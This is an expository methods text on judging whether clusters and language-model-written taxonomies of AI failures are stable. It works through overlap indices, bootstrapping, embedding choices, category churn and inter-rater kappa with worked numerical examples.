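### One cluster at a time

A developer who plans to work on time zones needs to know whether that particular cluster is stable, which the Jaccard overlap measures. Suppose the analyst reruns the invented example with a new seed, and the cluster that best matches the time-zone cluster contains 42 of the original 50 failures and 6 new ones. The two clusters together contain 50 + 6 = 56 different failures, so the overlap is 42/56 = 0.75.

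Different changes to a cluster can produce the same overlap score. If a rerun splits a cluster of 50 failures into two clusters of 25, the best match scores 25/50 = 0.5. If it keeps the 50 together but adds 50 failures about calendar dates, the best match scores 50/100, also 0.5. The split may mean that the original cluster mixed two errors, and the merger may mean that its description was too narrow. The analyst should therefore also report the share of original members that stayed together, which is 0.5 after the split and 1 after the merger.

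The adjusted Rand index can stay high when a whole cluster disappears, because large clusters contain far more pairs than small ones. Suppose the 1,000 failures in the invented example fall into two clusters of 215, sixteen of 30, the time-zone cluster of 50 and the counting cluster of 40. In a rerun, the members of the time-zone cluster scatter, five each, over ten of the clusters of 30, and nothing else changes. The adjusted Rand index is still 0.97, because the two largest clusters contain 46,010 of the 54,975 pairs that the first run put together and the time-zone cluster contains only 1,225. The time-zone cluster and its best match in the rerun now share 5 of their 80 combined failures, an overlap of 0.06, but the average overlap across all 20 clusters is 0.88. The developer would notice the loss only by checking the overlap for each cluster separately.

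Noise points complicate the adjusted Rand index further, because the analyst must decide how to treat failures that HDBSCAN leaves out. Suppose one run on 20 failures finds {1,2,3,4,5} and {6,7,8,9,10} and labels the other ten noise. A second run finds only {1,2,3} and {6,7,8} and labels 14 noise. If the analyst drops every failure that either run labeled noise, six remain, the runs agree on all of them, and the index is 1. If the noise points count as one large cluster, the index is 0.41, and 45 of the 53 pairs that both runs group together come from the ten failures both left out. If each noise point counts as its own cluster, the index is 0.43.

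Dropping noise points is the most misleading choice here, because the second run labelled as noise four of the ten failures that the first had clustered. It can still be useful if the analyst reports how many failures remain. Counting noise as a cluster inflates agreement by treating failures that neither run clustered as if they had been grouped together. The Jaccard overlap avoids the problem because it needs only the members of the cluster under test. Both clusters in this example score 3/5 = 0.6.

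### Resampling the failures

In 2007, Christian Hennig proposed a way to check the stability of each cluster separately. The analyst draws a new sample from the failures, clusters it, and finds the new cluster that best matches each original one. The analyst repeats this for many samples and averages each original cluster's Jaccard overlap with its match. The sample is often a bootstrap sample, which is as large as the original set but drawn with replacement, so some failures appear several times and others not at all.

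With 1,000 failures, each has a probability of 1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 0.63 of appearing in a given sample, so a sample will contain about 32 of the 50 time-zone failures. If the analyst compares the new cluster with all 50, even a new cluster of exactly those 32 scores only 32/50 = 0.64. Removing the failures that the sample missed from the original cluster before the comparison avoids this.

Sampling failures with replacement is a particular problem for HDBSCAN. A failure drawn twice lies at distance 0 from its copy, which shortens its core distance and makes its surroundings look denser than they are. Drawing 800 of the 1,000 failures without replacement avoids this. However, a cluster of 12 will then shrink to about 10 and may fall below the minimum cluster size. Losing a cluster this way is a reason to lower the minimum in proportion to the sample size, not evidence that the cluster is false.

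*FailureScope* ran 50 bootstraps of its 1,253 tasks and reports a near-perfect mean adjusted Rand index of 0.99. The embedding stayed the same throughout, so the result shows that the clusters do not depend on a few tasks, given the vectors, but not whether the vectors are right. Because the index is an average over pairs, it could also hide a lost cluster in the way described above.

The 18 models are a sample too, because each supplies one entry in a task's pass/fail list. *FailureScope* leaves resampling the models to future work, but it did rebuild its clusters 18 times, leaving out one model each time, to test how well they carry over to an unseen model. Comparing those groupings would have shown how much the clusters depend on which models were available. This matters more for its 363 conversations, which have results from only five models. A sixth model could divide the cluster of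 162 conversations that all five failed, by passing some of them.

Prediction strength, which Tibshirani and Walther proposed in 2005, also works by dividing the data. The analyst splits the failures into a training half and a test half and clusters each half separately into k clusters. Each test failure then also goes to the nearest centre from the training half. For every test cluster, the analyst counts the pairs of members that the training centres also put together. Prediction strength is the lowest of these proportions:

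$$ps(k)=\min_{j}\frac{1}{n_j(n_j-1)}\sum_{i\neq i'\in A_j}D(i,i'),$$

where $A_j$ is a test cluster with $n_j$ members and $D(i,i')$ is 1 if the training centres put failures $i$ and $i'$ in the same cluster and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the time-zone cluster in the invented example has 25 members in the test half, and the training centres assign 20 of them to one cluster and 5 to another. Of the 300 pairs, 190 + 10 = 200 stay together, so the cluster scores 0.67. If the other 19 clusters each score 0.95, the average is 0.94, but the prediction strength is 0.67 because it is the lowest cluster score.

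Splitting the failures in half can leave clusters too small to detect. ProbeLLM's 11 clusters for Claude 3.5 Sonnet average 13.55 members, so each half would contain about seven from each cluster, and HDBSCAN with a minimum cluster size of 10 would miss most of the clusters. Prediction strength also suits k-means better than HDBSCAN, because it assigns every new failure to the nearest centre and cannot label any as noise.

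All these methods reuse failures that the analyst already had. Testing on new failures is stronger, and Huang and colleagues come close to this by replacing the model that writes ProbeLLM's questions. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the writer, ProbeLLM found 6 clusters for Gemini 2.5 Flash. With Llama 3.3 70B it found 11, but it also had more failures to cluster, because the error rate rose from 31% to 56%. For GPT-5.2 it found 10 clusters with either writer. Huang and colleagues conclude that ProbeLLM is robust to the choice of writer, since both writers exposed many failures and the broad differences between models persisted. Their conclusion is about the method's ability to find clusters, and the ten clusters for GPT-5.2 could still be the same ten weaknesses both times or twenty different ones. To check, the analyst could embed both sets of failures together, cluster them, and count the clusters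 that contain many failures from each writer.

### Changing the settings

The most thorough published check on settings in this area is also from Huang and colleagues. They ran HDBSCAN on ProbeLLM's failures with 25 combinations of two settings. One was the minimum cluster size (3, 6, 9, 12 or 15). The other was min_samples (1, 3, 5, 7 or 9), which is the number of neighbours used for the core distance and so controls how readily HDBSCAN calls a point noise. For every pair of failures, they calculated the share of the 25 settings in which both fell in the same cluster:

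$$\text{Cons}(u_i,u_j)=\frac{1}{25}\sum_{s=1}^{25}\mathbb{1}\big[c^{(s)}(u_i)=c^{(s)}(u_j)\neq\text{noise}\big].$$

Here $c^{(s)}(u)$ is the cluster of failure $u$ under setting $s$. The mean of this consistency over pairs was between 0.55 and 0.82 for four tested models. They took this as evidence that ProbeLLM's failure modes are "not sensitive" to the choice of settings.

Huang and colleagues average consistency only over pairs of failures that share a cluster under at least one of the 25 settings. This is sensible, because most pairs are unrelated and would pull the average towards 0, but it also excludes failures labelled as noise under every setting. A pair that shares a cluster under just one setting is included with a consistency of 0.04, so a loose setting that joins several clusters into a large one adds many such pairs and lowers the average. However, a procedure that put all failures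 into one cluster under every setting would score a perfect 1, so the average needs a comparison with chance, which Huang and colleagues do not give.

The range of settings also limits the score. ProbeLLM's clusters for four models had average sizes between 10.61 and 13.55, and no cluster that small can exist when the minimum cluster size is 15. Two clear clusters of 10 failures each, for example, can appear separately only when the minimum is 3, 6 or 9, which covers 15 of the 25 settings. If their members become noise under the other ten, every pair within a cluster has a consistency of 15/25, so the average is 0.60. If the two clusters merge under the other ten, the 90 pairs inside the original clusters score 1 and the 100 pairs between them score 0.4, so the average is 130/190 ≈ 0.68.

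Both results lie inside the published range, so a mean of 0.60 or 0.68 could come from clusters as clear as these or from clusters whose members move between groups at every setting. "Not sensitive" is a generous description in either case, because at 0.55 a typical pair that ever shares a cluster is separated, or loses a member to noise, in 45% of the settings. A table of Jaccard overlaps for each described failure mode would show a developer which ones to trust.

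Every run in the sweep also used the same failures, the same GPT-5.2 descriptions of the errors, and the same model to embed those descriptions. The sweep therefore tests only the choice of two settings for one algorithm, not any earlier step in the pipeline.

*FailureScope* tried seven minimum cluster sizes from 5 to 30 and found between 7 and 10 clusters, which it describes as stable. Cluster counts have the weakness already noted, and these counts also fit poorly with the main results. *FailureScope* reports that splitting its largest cluster in two brought the total to 25, so HDBSCAN should have found 24 before the split. The sweep lists 9 at the minimum size of 10 used for the main results. The sweep therefore probably used a different version of the pipeline and is poor evidence about the 25 clusters.

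### Changing the embedding

*FailureScope* published a table showing what happens when the embedding changes. It compares mixtures of the paper's two vectors, with the weight on the text vector ranging from 0, where only the models' passes and failures count, to 1, where only the wording of the task counts.

| Weight on text | Clusters | Noise | Clusters that span several benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
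| 0 | 16 | 20.3% | 81.2% |
| 0.1 (chosen) | 25 | 3.0% | 86.7% |
| 0.3 | 14 | 23.7% | 78.6% |
| 0.5 | 12 | 26.2% | 66.7% |
| 0.7 | 8 | 16.4% | 25.0% |
| 1 | 15 | 45.2% | 40.0% |

The first and last rows use quite different ideas of similarity, so it would be surprising if they agreed. The difference between a text weight of 0.1 and its neighbours is more worrying. Noise rises from 3.0% of the 1,253 tasks (about 38) at a weight of 0.1 to 23.7% (about 297) at 0.3, so at least 259 tasks belong to a cluster at 0.1 and to none at 0.3. Removing the text altogether has a similar effect. The chosen mixture gives the most clusters and by far the least noise, and both figures change sharply with a modest step in either direction.

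The treatment of missing results is also part of the embedding. *FailureScope* tried four alternatives, including leaving the gaps unfilled, and got between 10 and 14 clusters instead of 25. The 0.99 from the bootstraps does not reflect this variation, because the bootstraps kept the vectors fixed and these alternatives changed them. That figure alone makes the clusters look far more stable than they are.

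In the invented example, the analyst could embed the 1,000 failures with a second text-embedding model from another developer, rerun the clustering with the same settings, and find the cluster that best matches the time-zone cluster. An overlap of 0.75 would be more reassuring than the same overlap under a new seed. If the overlap were 0.3 because the new cluster also included failures about dates and travel, the analyst should read the failures that moved before dropping the time-zone cluster, since the second model may just separate topics less finely.

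### Stable but wrong

Even a cluster that survives all four changes may not correspond to any real group of failures. The easiest case to follow is k-means with k = 2 on points spread evenly between 0 and 1, where there is no gap and so nothing to find. Suppose the boundary between the two clusters is currently at t. The centre of the left cluster is t/2 and the centre of the right cluster is (1 + t)/2. The next boundary lies halfway between them, at

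$$\frac{1+2t}{4}=\frac12+\frac12\left(t-\frac12\right).$$

Each round of k-means halves the distance between the boundary and the middle. A boundary that starts at 0.9 moves to 0.7, then 0.6, then 0.55, and it converges to 0.5 from any starting point. New seeds and new samples will therefore produce nearly the same two clusters, with an adjusted Rand index close to 1. If the points in the invented log were counting failures on lists of 20 to 200 items, spread evenly over that range, k-means would return "shorter lists" and "longer lists" on every run. The boundary would fall near 110 because that is the midpoint of the range, not because the assistant behaves differently on either side of it.

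A clustering can also be unstable when the groups are real. For example, if three tight, equally large groups lie at the corners of an equilateral triangle, k-means with k = 2 has to join two of them. The three ways of doing so are equally good, so small differences in the sample or the seed decide which two it joins. If the groups are large, two runs that join different pairs have an adjusted Rand index of about 0.10, even though the groups are clearly separated. The instability here is a sign that k is wrong.

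Ben-David, von Luxburg and Pál argued more generally in 2006 that, roughly, when a method works by minimising a total, as k-means does, its stability on large samples depends on whether one solution is best or several are equally good. An even spread of points has one best division into two, while the triangle has three equally good ones. Stability therefore doesn't show whether gaps separate the groups.

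That argument concerns large samples and an idealised algorithm, but a later simulation showed something similar in practice. In *Repeatability is not recovery*, Magsarjav, Mitchell and colleagues (2025) tested latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), a topic model that treats every document as a mixture of topics and every topic as a set of word probabilities. They generated documents according to LDA's own assumptions, so they knew the true topics. They made 50 collections of 1,000 documents each, using ten topics and a vocabulary of 1,000 words, and fitted LDA to each collection 50 times with different seeds. They repeated this for five sets of topics with different amounts of overlap.

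They then compared each collection's first fit with the other 49, and compared all 50 with the true topics. Their measure of instability combines the mean similarity $\bar m$ with its variance:

$$\sqrt{(\bar m-1)^2+\text{var}(m)^2}.$$

A mean similarity of 0.8 and a variance of 0.01 give a result of 0.20, so in practice the mean determines the result. Magsarjav and colleagues found that the fits were more similar to one another than to the true topics for all five sets when they compared full word probabilities. The same was true for four of the five sets when they compared only the ten most probable words of each topic, using the Jaccard overlap.

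The exception was the set in which topics shared no words, where LDA found the right top ten words almost perfectly. That result is hard to interpret because each topic in the set had 100 equally probable words, so its true "top ten" depends on how the program breaks ties. It still makes sense that stability would be a better guide when groups are well separated, but an analyst with a log of failures does not know whether they are.

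The main result is probably due in part to all 50 fits using the same documents. If a word happened to be unusually common in a collection, every fit would reflect that accident, unlike the true topics. Rerunning a clustering program on one log of failures has the same limitation, which is another reason to prefer testing on a fresh log to testing with a new seed.

For four of the five sets, at least one of Magsarjav and colleagues' stability measures reached its lowest point or levelled off near ten topics, the true number. On a collection of newsgroup posts with 20 labelled categories, the two measures based on top words were lowest at about 20 topics, but the measure based on full probabilities was lowest at 13, the smallest number they tried. An analyst can therefore use stability to narrow the choice of k, but the result may depend on which part of the output the measure compares.

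Real evaluation data shows that a stable result can be hard to interpret. In *JE-IRT*, Yao, Jarvis and colleagues (2025) placed test questions and 112 language models in one space, so that a model's position relative to a question predicts whether the model answers it correctly. They used k-means to divide the questions of MMLU, a benchmark with 57 school and professional subjects, into 57 clusters. The clusters matched the subjects only partly. Normalised mutual information, which measures how much a question's cluster reveals about its subject on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.38 with one text encoder and 0.41 with another. They report that this partial match held across seeds and for other numbers of clusters.

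Yao and colleagues conclude that models organise questions by the abilities they require, which need not follow school subjects. This may be right, but k-means would also give steady scores if it cut a continuous spread of questions into 57 pieces. Yao and colleagues also measured how far each question's direction lay from the average over all ten of their benchmarks, and saw several peaks but far fewer than ten, which hints that the questions form a few broad groups. If the partial match persists when k changes, the result doesn't single out 57 as the right number of clusters. New questions could help distinguish the two explanations, if the clusters predicted which models fail on them better than the subjects do.

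An analyst can also produce stability on purpose. Fixing the seed makes every rerun identical. Consensus clustering is a less obvious way. It runs the algorithm many times, records how often each pair of items ends up together, and builds a final grouping from those frequencies. Egger's TriTopic combines it with a step that pulls each document towards the centre of its cluster before clustering again. The standard deviation of TriTopic's score across seeds was 0.007, compared with 0.026 for BERTopic. Averaging removes the differences between runs but keeps any error that all the runs share, and the pulling step makes clusters tighter even if they were wrong.

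TriTopic's groupings matched the known labels better than BERTopic's, with an average normalised mutual information of 0.575 against 0.510 over four collections. BERTopic left an average of 19% of the documents as noise, which counted against it. The evidence that TriTopic improved on BERTopic comes from those labels, which a log of failures doesn't have.

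## Stability of categories written by a language model

An analyst can also have a language model read the failures, write a list of categories and assign each failure to one, without embeddings or a clustering algorithm. The categories then depend on the prompt and on the model's random choice of words, and there is no clustering seed or minimum cluster size to vary. Two runs may describe the same kind of failure in different words.

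*ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas* (Ashury-Tahan, Mai and colleagues, 2026) describes a procedure called ErrorMap, in which a language model writes the failure categories. The model first examines each wrong answer alongside the question, a reference answer if one exists, and correct answers from other models. It lists what a correct solution requires, finds the first major error, and gives that error a short label in its own words, such as "Incomplete solution set". It then reads the labels in batches of up to 500, drafting categories from the first batch and revising them as it reads more. Finally, it assigns each label to a category. It can repeat the process within a category to produce subcategories.

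Ashury-Tahan and colleagues ran ErrorMap on about 7,000 failures, roughly a tenth of the wrong answers that 83 models gave on 35 datasets. The result was ErrorAtlas, a list of 17 broad categories such as "Logical Reasoning Error" and "Unit Conversion Error".

Each step can vary between runs. The same failure can get a different label, the first batch can lead to different categories, and the model can assign the same label to a different category. The categories come from the labels alone, so a change in the labels affects every later step.

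Ashury-Tahan and colleagues tested the labels by rewording the prompt that produces them. New and old labels for the same failure had an average cosine similarity of only 0.53, where 1 is the maximum. They then read 100 examples. In 45%, the labels shared a concept that one of them expressed only in part. In 30%, the labels differed only in how specific they were, and in the remaining 25% they named different errors.

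### Matching categories by meaning

Similarity scores can also be low for labels that mean nearly the same thing. "Missing temporal specification for midnight setting" and "missing explicit time reference" scored only 0.21. Anyone comparing two taxonomies has to decide which phrases count as the same category, because nearly all of them would count as different if matched by exact wording.

Bagal, Ganta and Chellingi (2026), in *Same Feedback, Different Answer*, match categories by the meaning of their names. A program embeds the names and calculates the cosine similarity between every name in one run and every name in the other. It drops all pairs below 0.82. From the rest it chooses a one-to-one matching, in which no category has more than one partner. It takes the matching with the most pairs and breaks ties by the highest total similarity. If the runs have $K_1$ and $K_2$ categories and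 $M$ pairs match, the difference between the runs, called churn, is

$$\text{churn}=1-\frac{2M}{K_1+K_2}.$$

Churn is 0 if every category has a match in the other list and 1 if none does. In the invented example, suppose a language model reads the 1,000 flagged failures twice and lists five categories each time. Three categories in each list match, including "time zones" with "time-zone conversion", so six of the ten listed categories have a match and churn is 1 − 6/10 = 0.4. The two lists contain seven different categories between them, so their Jaccard overlap is 3/7 ≈ 0.43. One minus this overlap is about 0.57, which is not the same as churn.

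Choosing the most pairs can give a different answer from choosing the closest pair first. Suppose one run lists "time conversion errors" and "calendar date errors", and another lists "time and date errors" and "time-zone errors". The invented similarities are:

| | Time and date errors | Time-zone errors |
|---|---|---|
| Time conversion errors | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| Calendar date errors | 0.84 | 0.60 |

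Pairing the two closest names first uses up "time and date errors" and leaves a pair at 0.60, which is below the threshold, so churn is 0.5. The rule of Bagal and colleagues accepts the pairs at 0.85 and 0.84, so churn is 0. The rule is lenient in this case, but one-to-one matching penalizes splits. If one run divides "time zones" into "ignores daylight-saving time" and "gives the wrong date", at most one of the two can match the original, and the other counts as new.

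The matching threshold affects churn even more. Bagal and colleagues repeated the matching on the same stored answers at thresholds from 0.76 to 0.90. For Claude Fable 5 reading 1,000 records, churn was 0.44 at a threshold of 0.76, 0.62 at 0.82 and 0.81 at 0.90. A churn figure therefore means little without its threshold, although the procedures they compared ranked in the same order at every threshold. An analyst could set the threshold by having someone mark a sample of name pairs as same or different before calculating any churn.

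For matched categories, Bagal and colleagues also compare the number of records that each run reports. They divide the difference by the larger number, so a category with 50 members in one run and 40 in the other has a disagreement of 0.2.

### Ten runs on the same records

Bagal and colleagues applied these measures to customer-support feedback, not to model failures. They asked for the top five reasons customers gave feedback, the top three complaints and the most important feature requests, all from the same 1,000 records. They ran three procedures ten times on each question, all with Claude Opus 4.8. In the first, the model read every record in one call and made up its own categories. In the second, ten calls each read 100 records and an eleventh merged their answers. In the third, an agent looked up the categories and record assignments that an earlier process had stored.

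| Procedure | Churn, reasons | Churn, pain points | Churn, feature requests | Mean churn | Mean count disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One call | 0.756 | 0.719 | 0.820 | 0.765 | 0.244 |
| Split and merge | 0.689 | 0.904 | 0.931 | 0.841 | 0.247 |
| Stored taxonomy | 0.000 | 0.185 | 0.126 | 0.104 | 0.000 |

If every list had five categories, two runs with a churn of 0.765 would share only about 1.2 of them. Splitting the records reduced churn on the first question but did not help overall. Asking for consistency didn't solve the problem either. Bagal and colleagues had tried three prompts for the first two procedures and kept the one with the lowest churn, which asked for standard names and categories that did not overlap.

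These figures probably overstate how much a complete taxonomy would change, because the questions asked only for the most important categories. Suppose the records contain 20 equally common categories, and every run recognises all 20 but names five at random. Two runs will share 5 × 5/20 = 1.25 categories on average, so churn will average 0.75 even though the taxonomy is the same. Real categories differ in size, so the choice is less random. But a developer who asks a model for "the five main failure modes" still can't easily tell whether the list changes because the model finds different categories or because it picks different ones from the same set.

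The stored taxonomy did far better, but its perfect agreement on counts is almost automatic, because the agent read the same stored assignments every time. Bagal and colleagues acknowledge that the instability could instead appear when the taxonomy is rebuilt, which they did not test. In the invented example, an agent reading a stored taxonomy would report 50 time-zone failures on every run, even if rebuilding the taxonomy would have produced 35 under another name.

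Storing a taxonomy is still useful. A developer who wants to know whether time-zone failures became rarer between March and April needs the same category in both months, and Ashury-Tahan and colleagues offer ErrorAtlas as a fixed list partly for such comparisons. But a stored taxonomy, like a fixed random seed, keeps the categories the same without showing that they are real.

### Rebuilding a taxonomy from failures

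Ashury-Tahan and colleagues rebuilt ErrorAtlas twice and compared each new list of categories with the original by hand. The first rebuild used a reworded prompt and a different, larger sample of failures (15% instead of 10%). It reproduced 15 of the 17 original categories and added two that had no counterpart, which they report as 88% precision and 88% recall. The second used a smaller model and a 5% sample. All its categories matched something in the original, but it recovered only nine of the 17.

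Their method is more lenient than churn because it let several new categories match one old category. For example, they matched "Missing Required Element" to "Missing Required Content", "Policy Violation" and "Tone/Style Mismatch" in the first rebuild. One-to-one matching could pair at most 15 of that rebuild's 23 categories with the original 17, so churn would be at least 1 − 30/40 = 0.25. The second rebuild has 17 categories and at most nine pairs, so its churn would be at least 0.47.

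Some of the matches are also doubtful. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues pair "Unit Conversion Error" with "Incorrect Data Handling", and "Naming/Symbol Error" with "Data Retrieval or Lookup Error". Without these two matches, the first figure would rise to 0.35. Both rebuilds changed several things at once, and no one reran the original set-up, so we can't tell how much of the difference came from the prompt, the sample, the model or chance.

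*Your Thoughts Tell Who You Are* (Chen, Mao and colleagues, 2025) provides more favourable evidence, though its taxonomy covers reasoning patterns rather than failures. A language model compared the written reasoning of two other models and named the features that distinguished them. It could add more features whenever a classifier using the existing ones guessed wrongly which model had written a text. Chen and colleagues ran this procedure with five seeds on one pair of models and a set of code-reading questions, which produced 93 features in total. They embedded each feature's name and definition together, and a density-based clustering algorithm found 17 groups. Eleven groups contained features from at least four runs, three from three runs, two from two runs and one from a single run.

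Over the first five updates to the lists, many features appeared in only one or two runs, and they appeared in the other runs later. A procedure that stops after a few batches may therefore look much less stable than one that continues. The two models were also easy to tell apart (the classifiers averaged 97.2% accuracy), which probably made the same differences more likely to appear in every run.

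Pooling the features this way is a looser test than one-to-one matching, because several features from one run can fall into the same group. The recurrence figures allow at most 11 × 5 + 3 × 3 + 2 × 2 + 1 = 69 combinations of group and run, so at least 24 of the 93 features must have shared a group with another feature from the same run or fallen outside every group. The broad themes recurred, but the individual lists split them into finer categories, which were not necessarily the same from list to list.

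Yang (2026), in *TRUE*, tested a case closer to the usual one. A language model compared wrong solutions with reference solutions and wrote failure modes for narrow classes of problem, such as algebra. Yang selected five modes per class and repeated the procedure on subsamples of 5, 10, 20 and 40 items, three times each. The average Jaccard overlap for the six classes ranged from 0.59 to 1.00. Two lists of five that share four modes have an overlap of 4/6 ≈ 0.67, and two that share three have an overlap of 3/7 ≈ 0.43. Two comparisons with four shared modes and one with three would average 0.59, the lowest value Yang found, which corresponds to a churn of only 0.27.

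However, the overlap hardly depends on the amount of data, which is suspicious. For algebra, it was 0.59 with both 5 and 40 items. In Yang's other experiments, GPT-4o-mini solved about three quarters of the problems in the same mathematics benchmark. At that rate, five problems would contain only one or two failures, too few to reveal five failure modes. The language model may instead have listed the mistakes it expects in algebra. Almost anyone would list "Application of Formulas", one of the top modes Yang reports. The prompt can also suggest categories. ErrorMap's prompt gives "Factual Error" as an example of a good category name, and ErrorAtlas has a category with that name.

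An analyst can check for this by running the same prompt with no failures, or with failures from an unrelated subject, and comparing the resulting categories with the real list. If the language model in the invented example writes "time zones" when given no failures, then finding that category in all ten runs is little evidence about the assistant's failures.

Yang also ranked the modes by how much each one affected accuracy, using Shapley values, which average a mode's effect over all combinations of the other modes. Kendall's tau measures how well two rankings agree by subtracting the share of pairs in opposite order from the share in the same order, so identical rankings score 1 and unrelated ones about 0. Average tau ranged from 0.00 to 0.71. For simple code functions, the overlap of the modes was 0.89 at every sample size, but tau was never above 0.44. The three leading modes for that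 class had the same estimated effect, so their order was arbitrary, and a developer who always repaired the first mode on the list would have started with different modes on different runs.

### Same names, different members

The churn of 0.765 and the failure modes that return four times out of five come from different tests, so they do not necessarily conflict. Bagal and colleagues compared short lists of top categories drawn from a broad collection and matched categories strictly one to one. Yang compared lists of five within a narrow class of problems, where fewer categories are plausible. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues accepted loose matches, and Chen and colleagues pooled similar features into larger groups. Broad themes are also easier to find again than narrow ones, because nearly any set of failures contains some that fit a theme like "Logical Reasoning Error".

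None of these tests shows that the same failures end up in the same category. Bagal and colleagues came closest by comparing the records that each run cited as examples. The examples for matched categories had an average Jaccard distance (one minus the overlap) of 0.448 with one call and 0.461 with the stored taxonomy. But a run could cite at most five records per category, so two runs could cite different examples even if the category had the same members in both.

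Suppose two runs on the invented log both list "time zones". The first assigns 50 failures to it and the second 70, with 40 in common. The names match, so this category adds nothing to churn. The count disagreement is 20/70 ≈ 0.29, and the Jaccard overlap of the members is 40/80 = 0.5. If both runs had assigned 50 failures and shared only 25, the counts would be equal, but the overlap would be 0.33. Conversely, a second run might give the same 50 failures the name "ignores daylight-saving time". If the similarity between the two names fell below the threshold, churn would include one lost category and one gained category.

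One category name in ErrorAtlas is a poor guide to the category's members. "Inappropriate Refusal" returned under the same name in the first rebuild, but the original category includes the subcategory "Failure to Refuse Disallowed", which is the opposite error.

When two runs use the same failures, the analyst can match categories by their members instead of their names, using the Jaccard overlap as for clusters. If the runs use different samples, a language model can first apply both taxonomies to the same set of failures. The adjusted Rand index can summarise the agreement between whole taxonomies, but only if each failure belongs to exactly one category. ErrorMap meets that condition, but the feedback categories do not, because one customer's message can contain several complaints.

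It also helps to repeat one step at a time. In the invented example, the analyst could keep the list of categories fixed and have the model assign the 1,000 failures again. If the new time-zone category overlaps the old one by only 0.5, the model cannot apply the description consistently, and a good first step is to rewrite the description. If the overlap is 0.9 but falls to 0.5 when the model also rewrites the list, the boundaries between categories change from run to run.

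Categories need much less stability when they are used only to suggest corrections that are then tested. *AgentGrad* (Chu, Seo and colleagues, 2026) uses them this way to improve the prompts of cooperating language models. One model writes a critique for each failure that a corrected agent could resolve. A single call then groups the critiques, decides how many groups to form, and writes a general correction for each. The groups change from round to round by design, because the suggested minimum group size cycles through values such as 5, 3 and 1. AgentGrad keeps a new prompt only if it improves results on the group's own failures and then on separate validation data. It then discards the group, so a group that never forms again can still be useful. On HotpotQA, a benchmark of questions that require several facts, adding the grouping step raised the score from 69.3 to 71.9.

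## Human agreement on descriptions and membership

AgentGrad can discard its groups because no person has to understand them. But when a developer reads the description "converting times between time zones" and asks a colleague to fix the problem, both need to understand the phrase the same way. The phrase should also roughly match the failures that the clustering program grouped together.

An analyst can test whether people agree on a cluster's description and membership in three ways. The analyst can give two people the description and a set of failures, then compare the failures each picks as fitting the description. The analyst can also compare those picks with the cluster's members. Finally, the analyst can show people the members without the description, ask them to write their own, and compare what they write.

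Readers can agree with each other about which failures fit a description even when the description doesn't match the cluster. Suppose the describing model in the invented example had called the time-zone cluster "errors about times and dates", and the analyst mixed its 50 members with 50 other flagged failures, 30 of which concern calendar dates or durations. Because the description is clear but too broad, two readers would probably each pick about 80 of the 100 and agree on nearly all of them, although 30 of those picks lie outside the cluster. Readers who both match the cluster closely, however, can't disagree much with each other. If each reader's picks match it on 95 of the 100 failures, the two readers can differ on at most 10.

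Comparing people's own descriptions is harder, because different words can describe the same failures. One person might write "time-zone conversion" for the time-zone cluster and another "scheduling across cities", and people in one user study did describe the same cluster differently. The analyst can have each person sort failures by the other's description. If the two descriptions select nearly the same failures, the difference in wording matters little, at least in this log. People can also agree on a description but apply it differently. Everyone might write "complicated questions" for a cluster with nothing else in common, then disagree about which new questions are complicated.

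### Cohen's kappa

In the invented example, two people sort 100 failures into "time zones" or "not time zones". Each labels 10 of them "time zones". They agree that 6 belong in "time zones" and 86 do not, and they disagree on the other 8, so their raw agreement is 92%.

That sounds high, but most of the failures are plainly about something else. If each person had said yes to 10 failures at random, they would both have said yes to about 1% and both said no to about 81%, and so agreed on 82%. Cohen's kappa, which Jacob Cohen proposed in 1960, measures how far the observed agreement $p_o$ exceeds the agreement expected by chance, $p_e$, as a share of the largest possible excess:

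$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}=\frac{0.92-0.82}{1-0.82}\approx 0.56.$$

Perfect agreement gives 1, chance agreement gives 0, and agreement below chance gives a negative number.

Kappa does not show why people disagree. Suppose one person had said yes to 14 failures and the other to only 6 of those 14. They would still differ on 8 failures, and kappa would still be 0.56. In this case, one person reads "time zones" more broadly, perhaps by counting flight durations, and one added sentence in the description could settle all eight cases. In the original example, each person picked four failures that the other rejected, so the phrase is probably vague in more than one way. Along with kappa, the analyst should report how many failures both people accepted, how many both rejected, and how many each person alone accepted, and should reread the failures on which they differed.

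### Rare categories

Kappa also depends on how common the category is. Suppose two readers each judge correctly whether a failure belongs 95% of the time, and make their mistakes independently. They will agree on 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5% of failures, however common the category is. If half of the failures belong, chance agreement is 50% and kappa is 0.81. If only 5% belong, which is the time-zone cluster's share of the 1,000 flagged failures, each reader says yes to 9.5% of failures. Chance agreement rises to about 83%, and kappa falls to 0.45.

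The lower kappa reflects a real problem rather than a defect in the statistic, even though the readers are equally accurate in both cases. When 5% of failures belong to the cluster, the readers' mistakes on the other 95% produce as many yeses as the true members do, so half of the failures a developer would find on each reader's list don't belong there.

An analyst can therefore raise kappa by changing the sample. Drawing half of the failures from the cluster is a sensible way to get enough members to judge, but it makes the category common in the sample. The resulting kappa applies only to that mixture, so it can't be compared with a kappa from a random sample of the log.

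When a category is very rare, kappa depends on only a few failures. If each reader says yes to 2 failures out of 100, kappa is 1 when they pick the same two, 0.49 when they share one, and −0.02 when they share none. Positive agreement, the share of all yes answers that the other reader matched, is a useful companion figure. It is 12/20 = 0.60 in the invented example, and adding a thousand failures that both readers rejected would not change it.

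### More than two readers, more than one label

Fleiss' kappa extends chance-corrected agreement to any fixed number of raters. The analyst calculates the share of rater pairs that agree on each failure, then averages these shares across failures. The analyst estimates chance agreement from the raters' combined rate of yes answers.

Suppose a third reader in the invented example also says yes 10 times, and that all three readers say yes to 5 failures, say no to 85, and split on the other 10. In a split, one pair out of three agrees, so the average agreement is (90 + 10/3)/100 ≈ 0.933. Yes answers are still 10% of the total, so chance agreement is 0.82 and Fleiss' kappa is 0.113/0.18 ≈ 0.63. Cohen's kappa is 0.56 for the original two readers and, if the third differs from each of them on six failures, 0.67 for each of the other two pairs. The third reader's interpretation of the phrase may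 therefore lie between those of the other two.

*The Collaboration Tax* used both calculations for four expert annotators, who judged whether failed runs by teams of language models showed certain mechanisms of good collaboration. One mechanism was grounding. In some runs that lacked it, an agent assumed a mapping was correct without checking. Fleiss' kappa for grounding was 0.398, and the average over the six pairs was similar. That is low, but the share of runs on which a typical pair agreed depends on how often the experts said yes. It would be about 70% if they said yes half the time, and about 89% if they said yes 10% of the time.

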